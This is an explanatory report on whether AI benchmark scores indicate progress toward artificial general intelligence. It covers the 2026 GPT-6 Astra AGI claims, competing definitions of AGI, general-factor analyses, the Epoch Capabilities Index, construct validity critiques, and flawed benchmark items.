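# Do benchmark scores measure progress toward artificial general intelligence, and what should tests of adaptive intelligence include?

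## What benchmark scores are and what people mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ on how broad and how capable a system must be. Researchers and companies compare AI systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on many benchmarks have risen fast, and people often take this as progress toward AGI. Whether they are right depends on what the benchmarks measure and how they define AGI.

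### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The critical newsletter Tech Trenches quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips it used to train Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang therefore has a financial interest in the claim, though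 that does not make him wrong.

Neither man named a test. Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" in an interview recorded before the launch (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). He predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about people's opinions, and no measurement could settle it without first deciding whose threshold counts. The Next Web reported that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found no particular definition, test or threshold in either man's statement (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester,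 *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

Since those making the claim had supplied no test, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation; the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which it makes coffee in an unfamiliar house; and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which it does the jobs that people do for pay. The society also included a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

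The evidence for Astra covered the proposed dimensions unevenly. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (multi-step office workflows). The AGI Society could enter only "Prior GPT evidence" for Astra on the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot account for. Other proposed dimensions had no direct evaluation of Astra. The Society also declined to credit Astra with a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because a different and stronger OpenAI model had generated it.

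Its general finding was that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Neither Huang nor his critics could therefore point to an agreed test that Astra had passed or failed.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark begins with items, the individual questions or tasks. A scoring rule gives the answer to each item a mark, usually between 0 and 1, and in the simplest case the score is the average of the marks over all *n* items:

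score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A system that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%. If every question offers four choices, blind guessing would earn about 25%, so 70% is less impressive than it would be on questions with open answers. The score also depends on which 200 questions the test's makers happened to choose from a larger pool of possible questions. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), estimates how much the score typically varies because of that choice. With p = 0.7 and n = 200, it is about 3.2 percentage points, so a rival at 73% may be no better. Scores also vary because the same model can answer the same question differently on successive attempts. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that repeated runs can produce wildly different results, above all on tasks with many steps.

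A model takes a benchmark through a harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and turns the model's output into actions. The harness can change the score greatly. The non-profit foundation ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments that come without instructions. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Any score therefore reflects the model and the harness together. Burnell and colleagues accept this and would test the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use. They concede that this has an awkward consequence, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

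The last ingredient is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes players who failed the level, the baseline reflects the typical successful player and is harder to match than one based on all players. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A sample of specialists would give a third baseline, so the same machine could compare differently with humans depending on who was sampled. The test conditions matter as much as the choice of people. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code in another harness, it treated the results as the joint performance of model and tools, because the human players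 had no such help.

OpenAI itself published most of Astra's launch results. A Fortune reporter, Emily Forlini, compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered metrics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Such changes may have innocent causes, but outsiders can only tell if they can rerun the test, which is why the DeepMind researchers want a third party to audit both tasks and results.

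### When a score misleads

Even a correct and well-audited score can mislead, and the arguments about AGI keep returning to a few ways in which it does.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a much stronger successor could gain at most 2.4 points.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. If the training text includes an old exam and its answer key, the system can reproduce the answers without solving the problems. Contamination can also be subtler. *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), the technical report on the foundation's 2025 competition, argued that leading systems' reasoning still depended on the extent of their knowledge, and that this dependence had created new forms of contamination.

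The usual defence is a held-out test, whose items the makers keep private so that developers cannot train on them. ARC Prize, for instance, lets anyone play a public set of its environments but takes its headline scores from a separate "Semi-Private" set. Developers can still train on thousands of puzzles in the same style.

The most fundamental of these problems is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. If a reasoning test puts every question in dense legal English, a low score might reflect weak reasoning or weak reading, and no one can tell which from the score alone. The problem is worse for AGI because people disagree about what general intelligence is.

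### Five definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition and report that Shane Legg, one of their co-authors, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. It then became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin (2007). The book describes an AGI as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". It can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Many researchers now want to add self-assessment and learning to tests, and both were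 part of the definition almost from the start.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this definition into breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do that work without a person directing each step. According to press reports cited by Tech Trenches, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft instead defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. That threshold is a poor measure of intelligence because profit depends on prices and competitors as well as ability.

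ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", in line with the formal definition its co-founder François Chollet proposed in 2019. A system that has many skills but learns new ones less efficiently than a human would not meet this definition. Google DeepMind's researchers use human cognition as the standard. They divide it into ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and expect an AGI to match people in all ten.

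| Definition | What a test would have to include |
|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Practical operations of nearly every kind that now need human intelligence |
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Problems the makers did not foresee, and checks on what the system knows about itself |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A broad sample of paid work, done without step-by-step direction, with human workers as the baseline |
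| ARC Prize | Unfamiliar tasks, with a count of the experience needed to master them |
| Google DeepMind | Separate tasks for each human cognitive faculty, with a broad sample of adults as the baseline |

### One score, several verdicts

Under the charter's definition, Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is good evidence about one kind of valuable work. Under DeepMind's, it is evidence about reasoning and problem solving but not social cognition. Under ARC Prize's, it is little evidence because the score doesn't show how much training the skill took. In Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn better than people do from far less text. On that view, a high score that depends on a vast amount of training text is a reason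 to doubt the system's intelligence.

People also disagree about what a low score means. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench looks bad under the charter's definition if human workers complete more of the same workflows, so applying that definition requires a human baseline. The score would not trouble Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who told Musser that generality and level of performance are separate dimensions. He said a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. A system that will attempt any workflow someone describes to it is general in their sense, no matter how many it fails. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applies nearly the opposite standard. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people could not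 find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If AGI must match all of human cognition, one such failure would be enough to rule Astra out, however high its benchmark scores.

Each side of the debate accuses the other of changing what AGI means. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that recent accounts have weakened the term by replacing flexible competence in new situations with benchmark success or economic usefulness. Forrester says critics keep raising the standard, and that several of Marcus's ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Older definitions partly support both sides. Goertzel and Pennachin emphasised learning to solve new problems, which fits the view of Marcus and his co-authors. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already depended on whether a machine could do the work of a human intelligence,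 so the practical reading is not new. Gubrud's standard may also be easier to meet than it sounds, since Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, which reported the release of ARC-AGI-3, noted that the physicist who invented the term had recently said AGI was already here.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing progress toward AGI with reaching it. In the same Semafor report, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within months. ARC Prize called it meaningful progress but declined to call Astra AGI, because the benchmark's environments have fixed rules and closed goals that the real world lacks. These two judgments are consistent, because a result can be good evidence of progress without showing how far away AGI is.

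The rest of this report treats two questions separately. The first is whether scores on existing benchmarks, even many of them together, can support a claim of general intelligence. The second is what a test of adaptive intelligence must include. Adaptive intelligence covers how well a system handles tasks nobody prepared it for, whether it detects its own failures, and whether it retains what it learns.

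## The case that scores track general intelligence

People who read rising scores as progress toward AGI usually rely on several benchmarks. They point out that when one model beats another on chemistry questions, it usually beats it at programming and competition mathematics too. If scores on such different tests rise and fall together, they may depend on a shared ability, and many tests combined could measure something more general than any single test.

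The preference for many tests over one predates today's models. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, compared single tests, such as making coffee, with batteries of tasks like those psychologists give to people. A single test ends in a pass or a fail, so it can't rank two systems of similar ability, and success at one task is weak evidence of ability at others. A battery gives a numerical score and can cover many domains. McPherson also valued keeping the tasks unknown in advance to both the system and its makers, which only some batteries do. Many of the benchmarks in the studies below are public, so they lack this feature.

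### The general factor

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general ability, known as g, explained this. In statistical terms, a general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. To look for one in benchmark results, researchers express each model's score in standard deviations above or below the average model and fit an equation of this form:

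z(m, b) = λ(b) × g(m) + e(m, b)

Here z(m, b) is the standardised score of model m on benchmark b, and g(m) is the model's position on the general factor. The loading λ(b) is how strongly benchmark b depends on that factor, and e(m, b) is everything else that affects the score. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 and share nothing else, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The share of variance the factor explains is the square of the loading, which is 64% for the first benchmark and 81% for the second.

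Until a few years ago, there were too few capable language models for this kind of analysis, according to *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). That early study found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Other studies have found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed the largest sample. Similar analyses of other sets of models appear in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

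| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different tests and statistical methods. The 90% figure deserves the most caution because it comes from only 19 models, and because with five tests the leading component would account for at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were uncorrelated. Still, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40–60% as the usual figure for humans, so language models' scores seem to correlate with each other at least as strongly as people's do.

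Ilić and Gignac give further reason to take the general factor seriously. Their 12 tests had an average loading of 0.81 on it, and it accounts for about 94% of the variance in the total score. However, a single factor fitted their data poorly, and they had to add a narrower one for knowledge and for reading and writing. The pattern also appears in Danish, where *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one significant factor across eight kinds of task.

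Simple correlations between benchmarks support the same conclusion. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models that have taken both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A benchmark therefore typically predicts how models will rank in another category almost as well as it predicts how they will rank in its own. There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge, though the small sample makes that figure imprecise.

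### Other explanations for the factor

Scores can rise together even when no shared ability explains the correlation. Among children aged five to fifteen, spelling, shoe size and long-jump distance all correlate because all three increase with age. Release date can have a similar effect on language models' scores. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which inflates the correlations. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more between benchmarks.

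Size could have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor in the 2023 study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. But parameter count explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. The amount and quality of training data may explain some of the rest.

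A defender can accept all this and still argue that if more data and computing power raise scores on every kind of test, the improvement is general whatever its cause. That argument works for the abilities the tests cover, but less well for untested abilities, where the cause matters. Ilić and Gignac ask in the full title of their paper whether their factor indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". A model trained on textbooks, code and exam questions might do well across subjects because it has learned each one, but still be poor at learning something new. The correlations would look much the same whether the factor reflected general intelligence or achievement.

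### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known attempt to turn the general factor into a measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it as "a graph that tries to represent all of AI progress". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind it. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the research.

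The index addresses a practical problem. Recent models all score near 100% on old benchmarks, early models would all score near zero on new ones, and most models have taken only a few of the available tests. Ho and colleagues therefore place models and benchmarks on one scale, with this equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard. The function σ is an S-shaped logistic curve that keeps every expected score between 0% and 100%.

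On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and an illustrative slope of 0.1, GPT-5, which has a capability of 150 on the index, has an expected score of σ(0.1 × 5) = σ(0.5), or about 62%. A model with a capability of 167 should score σ(0.1 × 22) = σ(2.2), or about 90%, a gain of 28 percentage points. Another 17 points of capability, to 184, would add only 8 percentage points, for a score of about 98%, because the benchmark is close to saturation. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 175 and the same slope, the three models would score about 8%, 31% and 71%. The harder benchmark separates the two stronger models more clearly, which is why the index needs benchmarks of many difficulties.

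Capabilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together. They choose the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty for extreme values. They use 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with a third model.

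The fit does not determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by choosing scores for two models, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, and the scale has no maximum.

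A single capability estimate for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates with time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete, and found an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. The estimated capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the equation does not use release dates.

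### The index's values and trend

Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index by early September 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were within two points of it, too close to tell with confidence which of the three was best. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's figures. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so older scores change too. The original GPT-4 scored 126.2 in Epoch's September table and 122 on Globaia's chart.

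The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. If GPT-5 stays at 150, the November record implies a rise of about 19 points a year since August 2025, but a single new model is weak evidence of a faster trend.

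Epoch AI also finds that the best score began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found the same acceleration with their own method. But in simulations with no acceleration in capability, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, so they advise combining it with other evidence.

It is harder to say how much improvement a point on the index represents. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the equation, with a slope of 0.1, a 10-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall) by e, or about 2.7. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The step from an IQ of 115 to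 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on the index therefore shows steady progress in the odds of success on benchmarks, but not necessarily toward AGI, since no value on the scale marks AGI.

### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They looked for specialisation in the gaps between predicted and actual scores. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things.

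In an analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham removed the main component from the scores and found a smaller one. High scorers on it tended to be good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so he named it "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities.

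He describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep one, since training them to predict web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

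Burnham takes Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. In that world, he writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." He sees no limit in principle to how far developers could get this way, but they would have to keep paying, and we could infer little from high scores about abilities that nobody had paid to improve.

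Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%, 13 points above GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Defenders of a general ability can argue that it grew until the gap closed, but Anthropic may instead have decided to work on mathematics, and the scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The evidence from Claudiness is therefore weaker than it was, but the deep view is no better supported.

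The choice of tests also limits the index. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning, and a factor fitted to those benchmarks cannot reveal an ability that none of them requires. Agreement between benchmarks can also count against them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% factor as a sign that many current tests measure the same thing. Defenders respond by adding more varied tests. Epoch built one that measures whether models improve with practice at a complex board game, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the results suggested AI "struggles to learn from experience".

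To decide between his two worlds, Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. If they do, that would support the deep view. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of test.

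### The argument from performance

Another defence of the AGI claim does not depend on a general factor. In February 2026, Nature published a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we already "have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". Their standards require fair comparisons with people and no bias toward specifically human ways of thinking.

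Chen and colleagues begin by assuming, "as we think Turing would have done, that humans have general intelligence." They set aside the view that nobody has it, and add that human general intelligence "admits degrees". On this view, a system can be generally intelligent without being the best, or even good, at everything, since the same is true of people.

We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they can do, without examining how their brains work. If machines deserve the same treatment, a sceptic who denies that a machine is generally intelligent should be able to name a cognitive task that people can do and the machine can't. Once the machine learns that task, the sceptic has to name another or concede. Chen and colleagues say that "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Taken to its limit, the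 argument implies that calling a system "not general" would be meaningless if it could do every cognitive task.

Recent results give the complaint some force. By June 2026, critics could no longer cite FrontierMath's hardest tier as something models could not do, as they could have at the start of the year. Even some people who doubt the conclusion have dropped the older objections. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), who is less optimistic about human-level AI than Chen and colleagues, wrote that the familiar concerns "no longer seem probative" and would look instead at emotional understanding, the lack of individual lived experience, and how having a body affects learning.

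But not every critic has retreated to a new standard. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition and Chollet's 2019 definition already included learning, so a critic who cites poor learning from experience in 2026 is using a standard older than the models. Sceptics can also still name a task that counts against the models, namely Epoch's board-game benchmark. Chen and colleagues can reply that people also learn some things badly and that general intelligence comes in degrees. The dispute is then about how much weight a definition should give to learning, which more test scores won't settle.

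The phrase "no cognitive task" is also ambiguous. If it means every task on a fixed list, a developer could train a system on each of them, and success would show little about its ability on other tasks. If it includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet, no set of tests can cover them all, and the argument needs a reason to think that success on the tested tasks will carry over to the rest. We know much more about how human abilities go together than about how a new model's do, which weakens the reply that we judge people from limited samples too. An employer can learn a lot from a graduate's exam results because earlier graduates with similar marks went on to do the job, but a newly released model has no such record.

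## The case against inferring general intelligence from scores

People who infer general intelligence from benchmark scores reason, roughly, that if a test requires an ability and a system passes the test, the system has that ability. This inference can fail because the test covers only a small part of the ability, or because the system passes by a method that works only on that test. The score itself may also be wrong because some items are broken or the answers have leaked. Better tests would fix some of these problems but not all.

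### Finite tests and open-ended abilities

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can stand for a general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street story about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Their argument has four steps:

1. In practice, a benchmark's data define the task. "Language understanding" comes to mean whatever the chosen items require.
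2. Every dataset is finite, and particular people collected it from particular sources at a particular time.
3. A general ability works across contexts, including those the dataset leaves out.
4. A high score therefore supports a claim about tasks like those in the dataset, but not about the ability in general.

They support the second step with two benchmarks that researchers once treated as general. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. The makers of GLUE, a test of language understanding, gathered 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them largely for practical reasons such as licensing and data format. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human baseline on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

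Raji and colleagues don't think adding more items would help. They set AGI aside and discuss only abilities such as vision and language, but their argument should apply even more strongly to AGI, which includes those abilities and many others.

Taken literally, though, the argument would also rule out opinion polls. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand because they draw the thousand at random from a known population. General benchmarks can't do this because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to draw from. Benchmark makers also rarely sample at random where they could. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about abilities with no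 clear boundary, and weaker for something like writing database queries, where a representative sample is possible.

### Right answers and their causes

A different objection concerns how a system gets its answers. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that anyone who infers general intelligence from correct answers commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because general intelligence is only one of the possible causes of a correct answer. Missing cookies, he points out, don't tell you who took them. His argument runs:

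1. A system can pass a test by a general method, which would also work on other problems, or by a method specific to that test.
2. The score depends on the answers and not on the method.
3. The score alone therefore cannot show which method the system used.
4. Only a general method would be evidence of general intelligence, so the score alone does not establish it.

Chess is the classic example of a task that machines mastered without general intelligence. The programs that succeeded searched through possible moves and could do little else. Some people, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, had expected that winning at chess would require general intelligence.

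Roitblat draws on the philosopher Ned Block, who in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagined the most extreme case of a method built for one test. Programmers record every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

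Nobody could build Block's look-up machine. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would require (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recordings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That serves his purpose, but it does little to show that a real AI system works by look-up. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, observing behaviour carefully enough could show whether a system is intelligent.

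Roitblat's less extreme case uses the original ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People could generate and label the possible patterns in advance, and a model could report those labels instead of working out the rule. Roitblat finds this plausible because the puzzles draw on a small set of concepts. But a single 30-by-30 grid with ten colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible colourings, so the plan works only if those concepts rule out almost all of them.

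An inference can also be a fallacy in deductive logic and still provide good evidence. How good depends on how likely a system without general intelligence would be to pass:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass | general) / P(pass | not general)

A test's quality and secrecy matter so much because a pass is weak evidence of general intelligence if narrow systems often pass too. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 systems are general, and a test passes 95% of the general systems and 5% of the narrow ones. Then 19 general systems and 4 narrow ones pass, so a system that passes has an 83% chance of being general. If the answers are online and 80% of the narrow systems pass, that chance is only 23%.

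Roitblat and Block also disagree about how much credit a machine deserves. Roitblat argues that people do most of the work in today's AI by supplying the training data, the design and a well-structured problem. Block rejects the idea that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. He says a machine with its own general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would itself be intelligent. Neither argument establishes whether language models have such mechanisms, which is an empirical question.

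### Reviews of what benchmarks measure

Bean and colleagues examined whether benchmark makers show that their tests measure what they are supposed to. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 to study in detail.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
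|---|---|
| Define the ability they test | 78.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

When the makers did give a definition, the reviewers judged it to be contested in 47.8% of cases. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a separate review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre identified nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming.

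*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review and concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That conclusion goes too far, because a test can measure the right thing even if its makers never checked, and Bean and colleagues counted good practices rather than misleading scores.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning tests measure reasoning in particular, their rankings should match each other more closely than they match those from knowledge tests, but often they did not.

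Desai and colleagues found the same result in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted answers they had set aside, first using one ability score per model and then a separate score for each benchmark. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, a reasoning test differs from a knowledge test no more than from another reasoning test.

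People who believe in a general factor would expect this, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for one. Their finding about test format is harder for defenders of the factor to explain. They compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests across three formats: multiple choice, exact matching of written answers, and marking by another model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Scores may therefore correlate partly because of how the tests are marked.

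The study also found that BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may measure reasoning instead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ correlate more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The study used only single-turn tasks, so it provides little evidence about benchmarks where models use tools over many steps.

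### Broken items

A benchmark can test the right ability and still mark answers wrongly. Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project, and automated tests check the model's fix. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It chose these 138 because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected working solutions. Those tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI estimated a lower overall rate of invalid tasks, between 5% and 10%.

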